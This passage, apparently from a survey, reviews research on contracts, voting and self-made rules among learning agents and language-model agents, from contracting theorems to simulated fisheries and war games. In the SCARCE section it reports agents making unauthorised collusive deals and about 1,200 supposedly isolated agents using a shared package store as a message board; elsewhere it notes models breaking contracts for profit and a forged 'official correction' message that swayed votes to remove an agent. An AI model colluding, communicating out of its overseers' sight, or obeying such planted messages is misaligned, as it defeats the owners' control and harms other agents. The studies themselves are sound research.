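The agents have to commit before they act. Some earlier systems let agents give each other reward at any time, but Christoffersen and colleagues point out that such gifts cannot change a game's equilibria. Agent A could promise to pay B 2.5 if A defects, but after defecting A would have no reason to pay. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites a proof by Jackson and Wilkie that even binding promises do not lead to cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma if each agent makes them alone. This is one reason later designs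 require the other agents to accept a contract.

### Why a selfish proposer wants an efficient contract

The main theorem of Christoffersen and colleagues is about subgame-perfect equilibria. In such an equilibrium, no agent could gain by changing its own plan at any point in the game, even at points that play never reaches. This excludes empty threats, such as refusing to do a job that the contract would make profitable. According to the theorem, every such equilibrium of the augmented game achieves the highest total reward possible. It assumes that:

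- every agent can observe the whole state, and contracts can depend on everybody's actions;
- only one agent makes proposals;
- the proposer can choose any contract with transfers of up to M/(1 − γ), where M is the largest reward in a single step and γ is the weight of each step's reward relative to that of the step before.

Let W be the highest possible total reward, and let Vⱼ be what agent j would get without a contract. Agent j rejects any contract that gives it less than Vⱼ, so the proposer can keep at most W minus the sum of the other agents' Vⱼ. It can get this much by proposing a heavy fine for any departure from the best joint plan, and a signing payment that takes whatever each other agent would gain above its Vⱼ. Because the proposer keeps everything above the others' Vⱼ, its own reward is highest when the total is highest.

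In the prisoner's dilemma, W is 6 and B would get 1 without a contract, so A can demand a signing payment of 2 as well as the fine for defecting. Both agents then cooperate, and A gets 3 + 2 = 5 while B gets 3 − 2 = 1. The contract is efficient, but A keeps the whole gain. If B could have answered with its own contract and neither agent had lost much from delay, they would have divided the gain almost equally.

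When A asks for 2, B is indifferent between signing and refusing. If B refused, A could ask for 1.99 instead, but 1.999 would be better still, and so on, so A would have no best offer. B must therefore accept in any equilibrium.

The proof has a gap, because the agents vote at the same time and the contract needs every vote. If A and B both plan to reject all contracts, neither can change the result by accepting alone. Rejecting every contract and then defecting is therefore also a subgame-perfect equilibrium. Tewolde and colleagues note the same problem in their own version of contracting. The theorem would hold if agents always accepted a contract that made them better off, or if they replied one after another, as in the four-move protocol.

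The fine in the proof may also be too small. It equals M/(1 − γ), the most that an agent could earn in the whole game. But if an agent loses reward by doing its part in the joint plan, it could gain up to twice that amount by abandoning the plan.

Letting several agents propose would be fairer but may be less efficient. Christoffersen and colleagues construct a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which agent 1 makes the proposals only as long as it cooperates and agent 2 defects. After any other outcome, the right to propose passes to agent 2. In one equilibrium, agent 1 keeps this right by proposing a contract that requires agent 1 to cooperate and agent 2 to defect. Agent 2 signs, although the total payoff would be higher if both cooperated. Limiting the size of transfers is another way to make the division of payoffs fairer, but it can lower the total.

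### Experiments with one-number contracts

The theorem's contracts are far too large for agents to learn. With eight agents and four actions each, a contract needs an entry for each of the 4^8 = 65,536 combinations of actions in every state. *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (2025) raises the same objection to transfers that depend on actions. If the next state always reveals who departed from the plan, a contract needs an entry only for each pair of current and next states. With 100 states, this reduces the contract from about 6.6 million entries to 10,000.

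For their experiments, Christoffersen and colleagues wrote the contracts themselves and left only one number for the agents to choose:

| Game | Why selfish agents do badly | What the number sets |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | defecting always pays | what a defector pays the others |
| Public goods | investments grow by 20%, but everyone shares the proceeds | what an agent pays for each unit it fails to invest |
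| Harvest | apples grow back more slowly where few are left | the fine for picking an apple in a sparse area |
| Cleanup | apples grow only if the river is clean, but cleaning earns nothing | the payment for each piece of waste removed |
| Emergency merge | cars in front hold up an ambulance | what the ambulance pays cars for staying behind it |

In the public goods game with eight agents, an agent that invests 1 gets back 1.2/8 = 0.15 and so loses 0.85. A fine above 0.85 for each unit it keeps makes investing worthwhile. The designers let the agents choose any fine from 0 to 1.2, so the available fines already included ones large enough to work.

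The agents learned by proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard method of reinforcement learning. PPO was enough in the simple games but not in Cleanup with four or eight agents. Early in training, agents have not yet learned how to behave under a contract, so a good contract can look bad to them. Christoffersen and colleagues therefore developed a two-stage method called MOCA. In the first stage, which takes nine tenths of the training, agents practise under random contracts. In the second, they stop changing how they play and learn only which contracts to propose and accept.

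During the second stage, only two randomly chosen agents besides the proposer decide whether a contract passes. If each of the seven others has a 90% chance of accepting, all seven would accept 48% of the time, but a random pair would accept 81% of the time. The agents therefore learned to propose under a weaker veto than the theorem assumes.

In the prisoner's dilemma, groups of two, four and eight agents all reached the highest possible total reward. In the three complex games, MOCA did at least as well as a single program that controlled all the agents, and often much better, except in Harvest with two agents, who had so much space that selfish agents without contracts did best. In the public goods game, the single program beat MOCA, though contracts with ordinary training did well. MOCA could beat the single program without exceeding the optimum, because a program that controls many agents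 has too many combinations of actions to learn well. The results are totals for the group, so they don't show which agents kept the gain.

The experiments show that selfish learning agents can settle on a good contract when someone else has written it and left one term for them to choose.

### Emission cuts in RICE-N

A year earlier, Zhang and colleagues built RICE-N, a climate simulation in which agreements remove some of a region's possible actions instead of transferring reward between regions. In the basic protocol, each region offers every other region a deal that sets a minimum rate of emission cuts for each of the two, and the other region accepts or rejects it. Ten regions would make 90 offers (10 × 9) in a round, and they negotiate again at every five-year step.

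Suppose region A offers to cut its emissions by 20% if B cuts its own by 30%, and B accepts. A also accepts an offer from C that requires A to cut by 25%. The highest minimum applies, so A's action mask removes every rate below 25%.

Zhang and colleagues trained the regions separately with PPO and averaged the results over 100 runs. Global temperature rose less with this protocol than without negotiation. They present the protocol as a baseline that may not strike the best balance between the climate and the economy.

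A region that makes no deals has no mask, but it still benefits from everyone else's cuts. To address this, Zhang and colleagues suggest climate clubs, whose members agree on a minimum cut and on a minimum tariff against regions outside the club. A region could also set tariffs without an agreement, in proportion to the difference between its own cuts and another region's. With a factor of 0.5, a region that cut emissions by 40% would put a tariff of 10% on one that cut them by 20%.

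### Messages with a fixed meaning and cheap talk

In both systems, the designer decides what an offer means. In the earlier *Emergent Communication through Negotiation* (2018), Cao, Lazaridou and colleagues tested whether learning agents could bargain without this help. Two agents had to divide a pool of peppers, cherries and strawberries, and neither knew how much the other valued each item. They took turns until one accepted the other's latest proposal, and got nothing if they ran out of turns. The number of turns varied at random between 4 and 10, because agents that knew the limit could wait and make a lopsided final offer.

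The agents had up to two ways to communicate. They could show each other their proposals, which had a fixed meaning and became binding once accepted. They could also send strings of symbols that had no meaning at the start. These strings were cheap talk, meaning messages that bind nobody and don't reduce the sender's reward.

Self-interested agents learned to bargain with proposals, typically opening with excessive demands and then compromising. When they could exchange both proposals and symbols, they earned 87% of the highest possible joint reward on average. With symbols alone, they mostly repeated a single symbol and took turns claiming everything. They then earned 75%, no better than the 77% they earned without communication.

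Cao and colleagues also tested prosocial agents, which they rewarded for the total that both agents received. These agents achieved 99% of the highest possible total with symbols alone and 95% without communication. They had given the symbols a meaning, since a program could identify the second agent's values from the messages with 81% accuracy, compared with 20% by chance.

Cao and colleagues see this as evidence that language needs cooperation to emerge. *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (2020) reports similar failures of cheap talk among self-interested agents in other games. But a simpler explanation is that agents with only symbols still made proposals but could not see each other's, so they had to accept deals without knowing the terms. An agent could promise the strawberries and then keep them. Visible proposals, unlike symbols, had a fixed meaning, were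 binding and showed the actual deal, so the experiment can't establish which of these differences mattered. Cao and colleagues also suspect that cheap talk would work better if the same agents met repeatedly and could punish a lie.

### Learned commitments since 2025

In *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (Zhu, Subramanian and colleagues, 2025), agents negotiate without a ready-made contract or transfers of reward. Each agent proposes its own next action, sees what the others have proposed, and decides whether to commit. If all commit, the environment carries out the proposals. Otherwise, each agent acts freely.

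Zhu and colleagues' agents learned to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma, while agents trained with MOCA ended up defecting. Christoffersen and colleagues had achieved full cooperation with MOCA in the same kind of game. Zhu and colleagues explain that MOCA could not find an acceptable contract without a specially chosen set of contracts and hand-written rules. Much of MOCA's earlier success therefore seems to have come from its designers' choice of contract.

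The agents could also commit to several steps at once. In one game, an agent gains 2 by exploiting the other, which loses 1, and both get 0 if they try to exploit each other in the same step. No single step can benefit both agents, but they learned to take turns, which gives each an average of (2 − 1)/2 = 0.5 a step.

In a public goods game with up to ten agents, more than 99% of joint proposals led to agreement. However, training for this test penalised proposals that would leave any agent worse off. Agents could still reject any proposal, but the penalty steered them towards making offers that others would accept.

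Without payments, agents cannot compensate one another. Two agents could still take turns cleaning the river, but a car that meets the ambulance only once would get nothing for waiting, so it would refuse to commit.

In more recent work, the contracts are drafted by language models, which already know what words mean and did not have to learn to bargain by reward in these tests. In experiments by Tewolde and colleagues, models designed payment contracts for four games, chose one by vote and then decided whether to accept it. On a scale where 0 is what everyone gets if all defect and 1 is what they get if all cooperate, the average payoff was 0.80 with contracts and 0.07 without any such mechanism. As in the theorem, a contract can raise the total payoff but leave some agents with little of the gain. One version of Gemini 3 Flash averaged 1.14, more than it would have received under full cooperation,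 while the older GPT-4o averaged 0.45.

### Who carries out the contract

In all these experiments, the simulation enforces the contract at no cost, for example by adding 2.5 to one agent's reward and subtracting 2.5 from another's. Outside a simulation, the agents need something to pay with, such as money or processor time, and somebody has to be able to take it from them. Tewolde and colleagues note that a transfer may not work if what is transferred is worth less to the receiver than to the giver.

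An agent also cannot pay more than it has. Christoffersen and colleagues set γ to 0.99 in their experiments, so the fine in the theorem would be 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100 times the largest reward in a single step. An agent that owns less than this could profit by breaking the plan and defaulting on the fine.

*Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of enforcing agreements between language models. Pairs of models crossed a board of coloured squares, using a chip of the right colour for each move, and often needed chips from each other. Before moving, they could agree on which squares each would supply chips for. In one version, a program stored the agreed squares and transferred the chips automatically. A player that couldn't supply a chip it owed scored zero. In the other version, a second language model reread the whole negotiation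 at each turn and judged whether the agreement covered the move.

With the program, the average joint reward across all boards rose from 77% to 89% of the maximum. The table shows how often both players finished on boards where neither could do so alone:

| Contract | Both players finished |
|---|---|
| None | 61% |
| Enforced by a program | 79% |
| Interpreted by a judge | 46% |

Wyse and colleagues found the judge highly accurate, so it may not have been at fault. The two kinds of contract covered about the same number of squares, usually too few. But players with a contract in plain English made fewer additional trades, and more often gave the contract as their reason for not trading. They seem to have relied too heavily on an incomplete agreement.

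If nobody enforces the contract, agents can choose to break it, and Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues found that language models often do so for extra profit.

### Breaches that nobody sees

An enforcer also has to know what the agents did. Suppose the environment detects a defection with probability p and wrongly reports a cooperator with probability q. If the fine is t, defecting raises an agent's expected fine by (p − q)t. Defecting against a cooperator gains 2, so the contract works only if

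(p − q)t > 2.

With perfect detection, a fine of 2.5 is enough. If the environment detects half of all defections and wrongly reports a tenth of cooperators, the fine has to exceed 2/(0.5 − 0.1) = 5. When the two rates are equal, no fine works, because the reports contain no information about what the agent did.

Often the environment can measure only a result that several agents produced together. If the river in Cleanup gets dirtier, the pollution level doesn't show which of eight agents failed to clean it. The contract that Christoffersen and colleagues used avoids this problem by paying agents for each piece of waste they remove, but the environment then has to record who removed it.

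Bad luck can also make a breach hard to detect. In the supply contracts that Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues studied, only the supplier knows its stock, its current costs and how much has spoiled. The customer sees a short delivery but cannot tell whether the supplier was unlucky or saving money. A contract could reduce the payment for any shortfall, whatever the cause. The customer would then not need to investigate, but the supplier would bear the risk of bad luck, and a cautious supplier would ask for a higher price.

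### What the available contracts leave out

The efficiency theorem requires a nearly unlimited choice of contracts, but the experiments with learning agents offered very little choice. If payments in the prisoner's dilemma were capped at 1.5, A and B could reach a total of at most 5 through fines alone. In Harvest, agents could choose the fine for picking apples in sparse areas, but they could not agree to leave half the field alone for a while. Christoffersen and colleagues acknowledge that contracts must be flexible enough to reward the best behaviour but simple enough to learn. They suggest having agents learn which features of a situation a contract should depend on.

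The form of the contract also affects who benefits. Wyse and colleagues tested a version in which players promised each other points for reaching the goal rather than for squares. On boards where only one player needed help, 39% of these contracts gave points to one player and none to the other. When players bargained over squares, 49% of the contracts on such boards gave both the same number. The weaker player's average reward was 68% higher with these contracts than without, while the stronger player had no significant gain. Wyse and colleagues suggest that the models may have agreed to an even split because it was too hard to work out which squares would give the stronger player an advantage.

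## Language-model agents that draft and vote on rules

The learning agents that bargained over contracts chose one number in a contract someone else had written, whereas language models can draft a whole rule, read a rival draft and vote on both. Several experiments since 2025 have therefore started with an empty rulebook and let the agents write the rules. The experiments differ most in what happens after the vote. In some, an adopted rule is a text that agents may or may not follow, and in one the environment carries it out.

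### Votes without consequences

The game in *NomicLaw* borrows from Suber's Nomic. A group of agents reads a short case about regulating AI, such as a collision involving a self-driving car. In each of five rounds, every agent proposes a legal rule, justifies it and votes for one proposal, which can be its own. The agent whose rule wins gets 10 points. If the vote is undecided, the agents get 5 points each.

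Ten open models played in two kinds of group. In the mixed groups, ten agents each ran a different model, over 24 games (120 rounds) in total. Each uniform group had five copies of one model. Agents voted for their own rules far more often in the uniform groups. Llama 2 did so 87% of the time and Qwen 3 74%, whereas no model exceeded 44% in the mixed groups.

*NomicLaw* attributes this to the mix of models, but the groups also differed in size. An agent that votes at random picks itself 10% of the time in a group of ten and 20% in a group of five. Size alone cannot explain a rate of 87%, but it fully explains another reported difference. The votes connected 25% of the possible pairs of voter and candidate in uniform groups and 11% in mixed ones. This is not evidence of closer mutual support in uniform groups, because each agent casts exactly one vote, so five agents always connect 5 of 20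 possible pairs and ten agents always connect 10 of 90.

The scoring also rewards deadlock. If all ten agents vote for themselves, each gets 5 points. A win gives 10 points to one agent and nothing to the other nine, an average of 1 point each. No agent can gain by breaking the deadlock alone, because its vote would make another agent win. Agents that only tried to maximize their points could therefore vote for themselves every time, yet 90 of the 120 mixed rounds produced a winner. DeepSeek-R1 won 21 rounds and Llama 2 won 16, while Gemma 3 and Llama 3 won one each.

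The models evidently voted on some other basis, perhaps the quality of the rules or the style of the justifications. The experiment cannot distinguish between these, and it did not test whether winning rules differed in substance from losing ones. No agent had to follow the winning rule, so the votes are weak evidence of how agents choose rules that will bind them.

### Rules from within and from outside

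*Internal vs. External* (Niranjani, Kumar and Tan, 2026) compared rules that agents made for themselves with rules that a search program made for them. Six agents running the open model GPT-OSS-120B played three games: a grid world with two building projects, a public goods game, and a market in which traders swapped resources without knowing one another's goals. An overseer eliminated the least successful agent every ten turns.

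In the deliberation condition, the agents began without rules. Every ten turns, each agent could propose up to two amendments. The agents voted on these without debating them, and a majority of the votes cast decided each one.

The outside method comes from Kumar and colleagues, whose evolved rules for the grid world outscored three general principles. A language model edits a set of rules, trial games score the result, and the search then edits mainly the best sets. Three populations of ten rule sets develop separately for up to 30 iterations and exchange their best members every five. Keeping them separate helps the search avoid getting stuck. In the original work, three searches with a single population reached best scores of 0.255, 0.364 and 0.536, while two searches with three populations reached 0.530 and 0.577. Messages and other social acts made up 0.9% of the agents' actions under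 the best rules, compared with 62.2% under the general principles.

Niranjani and colleagues ran each condition ten times in each game, using the same kind of score for productivity, survival and conflict:

| Game | No rules | Agents' own rules | Evolved rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid world | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.46 |
| Public goods | 0.34 | 0.38 | 0.47 |
| Trading | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.44 |

The evolved rules beat the agents' own by 0.139 in the grid world and by 0.096 in the public goods game, or by 44% and 26%. Both differences are much too large to put down to chance. The agents' own rules were significantly better than none only in the public goods game, and no method made a significant difference in trading. (The grid world lasted 80 turns here instead of the original 40. The overseer therefore eliminated everyone, and no rules could score above 0.5.)

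The search had advantages over the agents. It used the scoring formula and could test its rules over many games, and its finished rules applied from the first turn. The agents had only general instructions to consider productivity, survival and cooperation, and they had to write and vote on rules while playing. The comparison therefore measures the benefit of testing rules in advance as well as the benefit of having them written from outside the game. A fairer test would let the agents try their amendments in a copy of the game before voting.

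The evolved rules did badly when the game changed. In the public goods game, they required every player to put all 10 tokens into the pool each round, to spend one token punishing a player who had not, and to announce that it would contribute. This works when the pool grows by half before the players share it. Niranjani and colleagues kept the rules but made the pool shrink by a quarter instead. The evolved rules then scored 0.477, lower than the scores with the agents' own rules (0.536) and with no rules (0.513).

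The scores understate the damage because they measure players' wealth relative to what the players would earn if everyone contributed everything. The evolved rules scored about as well as before, but each player's income fell from 15 tokens a round to 7.5, less than the 10 that keeping everything would have brought in.

Niranjani and colleagues conclude that rules made by the agents adapt to the incentives, but one of their own results makes this doubtful. In one version they tested, the pool returned exactly as many tokens as the players put in, so contributions could not affect average wealth. Deliberating agents still scored 0.465, compared with 0.422 for agents without rules. Something other than contributions must have caused this difference, and it may also explain part of the difference in the other versions.

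### Penalties that nobody applied

Of the 30 deliberating groups, 29 adopted penalties, such as a cut in resources for contributing too little, but none proposed that agents punish one another at their own expense. The groups wrote the penalties as if the game would apply them automatically, which it could not do. The agents may have been willing to penalise one another but misunderstood who would do it. This seems more likely than the explanation Niranjani and colleagues suggest, that a group that governs itself is reluctant to make rules that punish its own members.

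It is also unclear how much the evolved punishment rule mattered. Only the public goods game had an action for punishing a player, and measured spending on punishment was zero in every run. The threat of punishment may have kept players contributing, or they may just have followed the instruction to contribute 10 tokens.

A designer could prevent this misunderstanding by telling the agents which penalties the environment can carry out. A proposal form could also require agents to specify who will enforce each sanction and what the enforcer will do. The rule "Members who contribute less than 7 tokens lose 5%" would then be incomplete until it specified who would deduct the 5%.

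### Rules that form without a vote

Agents can also follow a rule they have never formally adopted. In *SCARCE*, Kumar, Abebe and colleagues (2026) studied five coding agents that shared one computer, which only one of them could use at a time. Each had to rebuild a program from its executable file and documentation. In the basic setting, each agent had 25 minutes and could make little progress without running the program.

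The agents bargained over computing time in four steps:

1. Each agent states the place in the queue it wants, for how long, and how many of its 1,000 credits it bids.
2. Each gives its reasons.
3. Agents may exchange private messages.
4. Each submits a ballot with a complete schedule, including the order, the times and the payments.

A scheduler then allocates the time according to the ballots. The agents vote only on the schedule, so no rule is ever put to a vote. Their instructions make bids the main criterion and leave the agents to work out conventions for the rest. In one case, a tie-break rule came into force because agents used it. One agent proposed breaking ties by ascending task number, because every agent could apply that rule without further discussion. Another later cited "the board's established tie-break" when it placed itself third and task 76 fourth.

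Agents made or cited rules in 19% of negotiation rounds with Claude Opus 5, 7% with Kimi K3 and 5% with each of two GLM models. With four older or smaller models, they did so in 2% of rounds or none. Language models did the classifying, so the exact percentages depend on their judgment.

When agents running GLM-5.3 could remember earlier rounds and tasks, they formed coalitions in 27% of rounds and traded favours in 18%. Without lasting memory, they did neither. An agent that forgets a promise can't keep it or hold another agent to it. Even with memory, some of these arrangements later gave way to bidding wars.

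Kumar, Abebe and colleagues have not established whether the rules helped the group. A neutral tie-break probably reduces arguments. But some agents made standing deals to take turns at the front of the queue, much as bidders in an auction might agree whose turn it is to win. In a few rounds, a coalition favoured its own members over an outsider with a similar request. The agents' owners had not authorised the deals or the favouritism.

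Such rules can also form outside experiments. Kumar, Abebe and colleagues cite an incident at OpenAI in which about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation used a shared store of software packages as a message board. They invented conventions such as HOLD and VETO for managing shared files. When a rule forms through use, an auditor has to reconstruct it from the agents' messages, whereas a formal vote records what the rule is and who supported it.

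### A fishery that makes its own laws

Rehm's simulated fishery, GovSim-SelfGovern, combines drafting, a formal vote and automatic execution. Five agents share a lake for up to 12 rounds. Each needs 7 fish a round, from its catch or its savings, and starves if it falls short. The fish left in the lake double after each round, up to the lake's capacity, so a full lake can supply half its capacity every round. Rehm used three settings:

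| Setting | Capacity of the lake | Sustainable catch per round | Needs of five agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abundance | 100 | 50 | 35 |
| Duress | falls from 100 to 65 | 32.5 | 35 |
| Fatal scarcity | falls from 100 to 56 | 28 | 35 |

Under duress, all the agents can survive if they save enough while fish are plentiful. Under fatal scarcity, the lake eventually falls 7 fish short each round, the amount one agent needs.

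After fishing, the agents discuss the situation, and each may propose a law, an amendment or a repeal. Each law is a Python function. Once a proposal passes a trial in a sandbox (a copy of the world), each voter sees its name and author, a one-sentence summary, and a list of anything the law changed in the trial. The proposal takes effect if it wins a majority vote.

Rehm ran each setting 40 times with lawmaking and 40 times without. Each of eight models played five runs per condition and controlled all five agents. The main measure was survival of the intact community, which means reaching the end of round 12 without anyone starving:

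| Setting | Without laws | With laws |
|---|---|---|
| Abundance | 52.5% | 75.0% |
| Duress | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| Fatal scarcity | 0.0% | 2.5% |

The word "intact" is somewhat misleading, because members the group votes to remove do not count as losses. The 2.5% under fatal scarcity is a single run, in which the agents passed a law that removed four of their five members.

Under abundance, there were 30 successes with lawmaking and 21 without. The probability of a difference this large arising by chance is .035. But Rehm made six such comparisons between runs with and without laws, and six independent tests, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, have a 26% chance of producing at least one. After correction for the six tests, the probability is .211, so the benefit is plausible but not established. Results also varied by model. With lawmaking, Claude Haiku 4.5 went from no successes in five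 runs to four, while Mistral Small 4 fell from three to one.

### Removal laws at the vote

In these runs the agents made 2,171 valid proposals and enacted 531 of them, about a quarter. Their success depended heavily on the type of law:

| Type of law | Share of proposals | Share that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Catch limits | 46.6% | 35.4% |
| Welfare payments | 29.5% | 23.4% |
| Removal, with a victim named in the preview | 16.9% | 1.6% |
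| Removal, with nobody named in the preview | 4.5% | 7.1% |

Only six of the 366 laws whose preview named a victim passed. Because the agents could draft such laws, Rehm concludes that the obstacle was ratification, the group decision that puts a proposed rule into force.

Self-interest explains part of this. In about 98% of removal laws, the code selected members by a criterion, such as their position in a list, rather than by name, so the preview showed who would be affected. Under fatal scarcity and without extended reasoning, an agent voted for a removal law it had written 66% of the time when the preview named only others, and 19% of the time when the preview named that agent.

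The drafts were also hard to pass. Under fatal scarcity, the previews of 118 laws named victims. Of these laws, 91 would have removed at least two members at once, and only one of the 91 passed. A law that would remove three of five voters cannot win a majority unless at least one of the three votes for its own removal. Some of these laws may have been realistic, since an overfished lake feeds fewer agents, but removing one member early would have been enough. Self-interest explains only part of the opposition, because agents that a law would have spared voted for it only 18% of the time.

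To test whether the vote was the only problem, Rehm let one agent enact valid laws alone. All 32 removal laws then took effect, but only 6 of the 40 runs succeeded, and the same model accounted for four of those. GPT-5.4 Mini and GPT-5.4 Nano also had trouble before the vote, proposing no removals in the ordinary runs under fatal scarcity.

Two other changes each raised the number of successes from 1 to 11 out of 40. When the models reasoned at length before proposing and voting, the share of all laws that passed rose from 24% to 62%, and every success involved removing members. When the group started with a treasury of 100, removal proposals almost disappeared, and 10 of the 11 successful groups kept all five members. The treasury could cover a shortage of 7 a round for all 12 rounds (84 in total), but the agents still had to pass laws to distribute it. Giving agents shared resources seems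 better than making removals easier to pass.

### One law in five versions

Removal laws whose preview named nobody, because their condition was not yet true, passed more often in the games, but they may also have differed in other ways. Rehm therefore ran a controlled replay with a law that Mistral Small 4 had written during one of the games. In simplified form, it was

```python
if world.stock <= t:
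    limit_catches(world)
    for agent in world.agents:
        if agent.last_catch + agent.account < world.poverty_line:
            agent.active = False
```

Rehm changed only the threshold t and the last line. With t just above the current stock, the law removes one member at once and the preview names that member. With t at 10, well below the current stock, the law does nothing yet and the ballot shows no effects. In two harmless versions, the last line raises the same member's catch limit instead of removing it. In a fifth version, the removal is deferred, but the ballot adds a true sentence naming the member who would be removed.

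The eight models cast 2,382 usable votes on these versions. In half of the cases, the member at risk was the voter.

| Timing and preview | Approval of removal | Approval of the harmless version |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate, victim named | 8.3% | 60.1% |
| Deferred, nobody named | 54.7% | 63.0% |
| Deferred, victim named in an added sentence | 32.6% | not tested |

When the law took effect at once, approval was about 52 percentage points lower if it removed the member instead of helping it. When the law was deferred, the gap was only 8 points. The models varied widely. Haiku 4.5 approved all 60 deferred removals it was given and none of the immediate ones, whereas GPT-5.4 Nano rejected nearly all of both.

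The voters had not simply overlooked the removal. The summary said that the law would deactivate members, and 67% of voters on the deferred version mentioned this in their reasons. Rehm also replaced the summary with the full source code for half of the ballots. Even more voters then mentioned the removal (80%), but a large gap remained:

| Voters saw | Immediate removal, victim named | Deferred removal, nobody named |
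|---|---|---|
| Summary | 12.3% | 74.3% |
| Source code | 4.2% | 35.4% |

Rehm points out that the ratio between the columns rose from six to eight, but the difference halved, from 62 percentage points to 31. This does not mean that the code had exposed a hidden harm, because approval of the harmless deferred law also fell, from 80.8% to 45.2%. Code seems to have made the voters more cautious about laws in general, and the additional penalty for removing someone barely changed.

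### Timing and names

Of the two main versions of the law, the immediate one is certain to remove someone, while the deferred one may never do so. In the games, 28 of the 31 enacted laws that named a victim were followed by a removal, compared with 24 of the 66 that named nobody. A voter can therefore reasonably object less to a deferred law.

Rehm then tested timing and naming separately. One new version removed a member immediately, but its preview showed only that the law would remove "1 agent".

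| | Nobody named | Victim named |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate removal | 15.0% | 9.3% |
| Deferred removal | 55.0% | 33.0% |

Deferring the removal raised approval by 24 to 40 percentage points, while leaving out the victim's name raised it by 6 to 22, so most of the difference between 8% and 55% approval comes from when the law takes effect. Names mattered mainly to agents who saw their own name. Naming the victim of a deferred removal reduced approval from 54% to 15% when the victim was the voter, and from 56% to 51% when it was another agent.

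A rule can be easier to accept when nobody knows whom it will affect, so high approval of a deferred law is not necessarily a mistake. In the replay, however, the ballot also listed each member's catch and savings, so a careful voter could have worked out who was at risk. The agents may have neglected that risk. These results come from one law in one game, so the effect sizes may not hold for other rules.

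### Designing ballots and previews

A preview that shows only a law's immediate effects can be accurate but omit its most important effect. In one run with extended reasoning, Qwen 3.5 122B wrote a law that set every catch limit to 7 and rechecked each round whether each member could stay. The preview listed all five members as active, and the law passed by five votes to none. Two rounds later, it removed four of them.

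The sandbox could instead run each law on several possible states. A ballot for the replayed law might read, "Stock at 50: no change. Stock at 10: removes any member with fewer than 7 fish, at present Kate." Rehm did not test such a ballot, but the closest version, with the added sentence about the future victim, reduced approval from 55% to 33%. The information would therefore probably affect the vote.

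Testing several states would also catch laws that cannot work. In one run with a treasury, the agents enacted a law to top up poor members' savings, but the law did not deduct the money from the treasury. It passed its trial because nobody was poor at the time. Later, the rule against creating money cancelled every payment under the law.

Whether a ballot should name the members at risk depends on the kind of law. If a law punishes a particular member, the ballot should name that member, who may be able to show that the accusation is false. For a general rule, a name mostly seems to prompt the member concerned to protect itself, and the others may be able to judge the rule from its conditions and the number of members at risk. But leaving names out deprives members of a warning, so a designer who does this should give them another way to challenge the rule when it is about to be applied to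 them.

Voters should probably have both a summary and the code. In the games they saw only a summary, written by the same model that drafted the laws and voted on them. A summary can repeat a drafter's mistake. The law that removed four of five members was described as a "fair lottery", but its code ranked members by how long they had been active. All five had presumably been active equally long, so their order in a list would have decided who stayed. Rehm compared a summary with code but never showed voters both together, so it is unclear whether the code would help them catch such errors without making them suspicious of good laws.

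Agents also need to know which statements on a ballot they can trust. In an exploratory test, Rehm searched for a message that would persuade Qwen 3.5 Flash to remove a member while the lake could still feed everyone. The most effective message posed as an official correction and falsely stated that fish were fatally scarce and that the victim had consented and would receive support afterwards. It raised approval from 3 votes in 40 to 37. Messages that used ordinary peer pressure had reached at most 70% approval during the search. A ballot should therefore take its facts from the environment's own records and label anything that another agent has written.

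## Whether an agreed rule becomes a shared norm

Suppose A and B, negotiating on behalf of a hundred agents that share one machine, want a rule against overlapping large jobs. The rule can fail at any of four steps. First, A and B have to agree on it. The other 98 agents then have to adopt it, and enough of them have to keep it when they would gain by breaking it. Finally, the rule has to last as old agents leave and new ones arrive.

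Small losses at each stage can keep an agreed rule from becoming a shared norm. If 95% of the agents adopt the rule and 95% of those comply, about 90% follow it, which just meets the usual threshold when observers identify norms by counting how many agents follow them. If a tenth of the agents then leave and their replacements ignore the rule, the share falls to about 81%, below that threshold.

### When refusing is rational

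Ricci (2026), in *Age of LLM*, had 15 language models play 54 two-player war games. A player can win by destroying the enemy base with tanks or a nuclear bomb, but sees only the area around its own units and buildings and never learns how much uranium its opponent holds. The players could also make three kinds of offer, and they refused nearly all of them:

| Offer | Effect if accepted | Made | Accepted |
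|---|---|---|---|
| Peace | the match ends in a draw, with 1 point each | 14 | 1 |
| Ceasefire | no conventional attacks for three turns | 46 | 3 |
| Ultimatum | the receiver surrenders for 0.5 points and the sender gets 3 | 59 | 3 |

A win earns 3 points and a defeat none. A player with a probability p of winning expects 3p points from fighting on, so it should refuse peace if p is above 1/3. If one player's chance is below 1/3, the other's is normally above 2/3, so the other player should refuse. Both could gain from peace only if there were a substantial risk of mutual destruction, which earns neither player anything and never happened in the 54 matches. Two players that judged their chances correctly would therefore almost never agree on peace.

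The one peace agreement fits this account, because the proposer seems to have made a mistake. DeepSeek V4 Pro had 24 units of uranium, one fewer than a bomb requires, and everything else it needed for a launch. It claimed to have 25 and threatened to attack unless GLM 5.2 accepted a draw. GLM 5.2, which had only 11 units, accepted. DeepSeek could probably have won within a turn or two, or at least demanded a surrender.

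A ceasefire is closer to a rule, since it restricts what both players may do afterwards. But it bans only conventional attacks. Either player can still launch a bomb, though this takes more uranium than usual, and bombs decided 46 of the 54 matches. The player with more uranium can use the ceasefire's three turns to catch up on its other preparations while its opponent's tanks cannot attack. A ceasefire that also banned launches might have been easier to accept.

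Only the ultimatum adds points to the total, and a player whose chance of winning is below 1/6 should accept it. However, a player that cannot see its opponent's uranium may not know that it is losing. The scoring and the secrecy therefore explain the low acceptance rates at least as much as any reluctance to agree. In the supply contracts that Sajja and Zimmermann studied, where a deal could benefit both sides, models agreed almost every time.

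### Different standards of fairness

Agents can fail to agree on a rule when several rules would benefit them all. Stastny, Riché and colleagues (2021) argue in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* that this can happen even if each agent has a reasonable standard of fairness, because the standards may favour different rules.

Suppose A and B can either give large jobs priority, which saves A 8 hours a month and B 2, or follow a rota, which saves each of them 4. Without an agreement they save nothing.

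| Option | A saves | B saves | Total | Smaller share | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Priority for large jobs | 8 | 2 | 10 | 2 | 16 |
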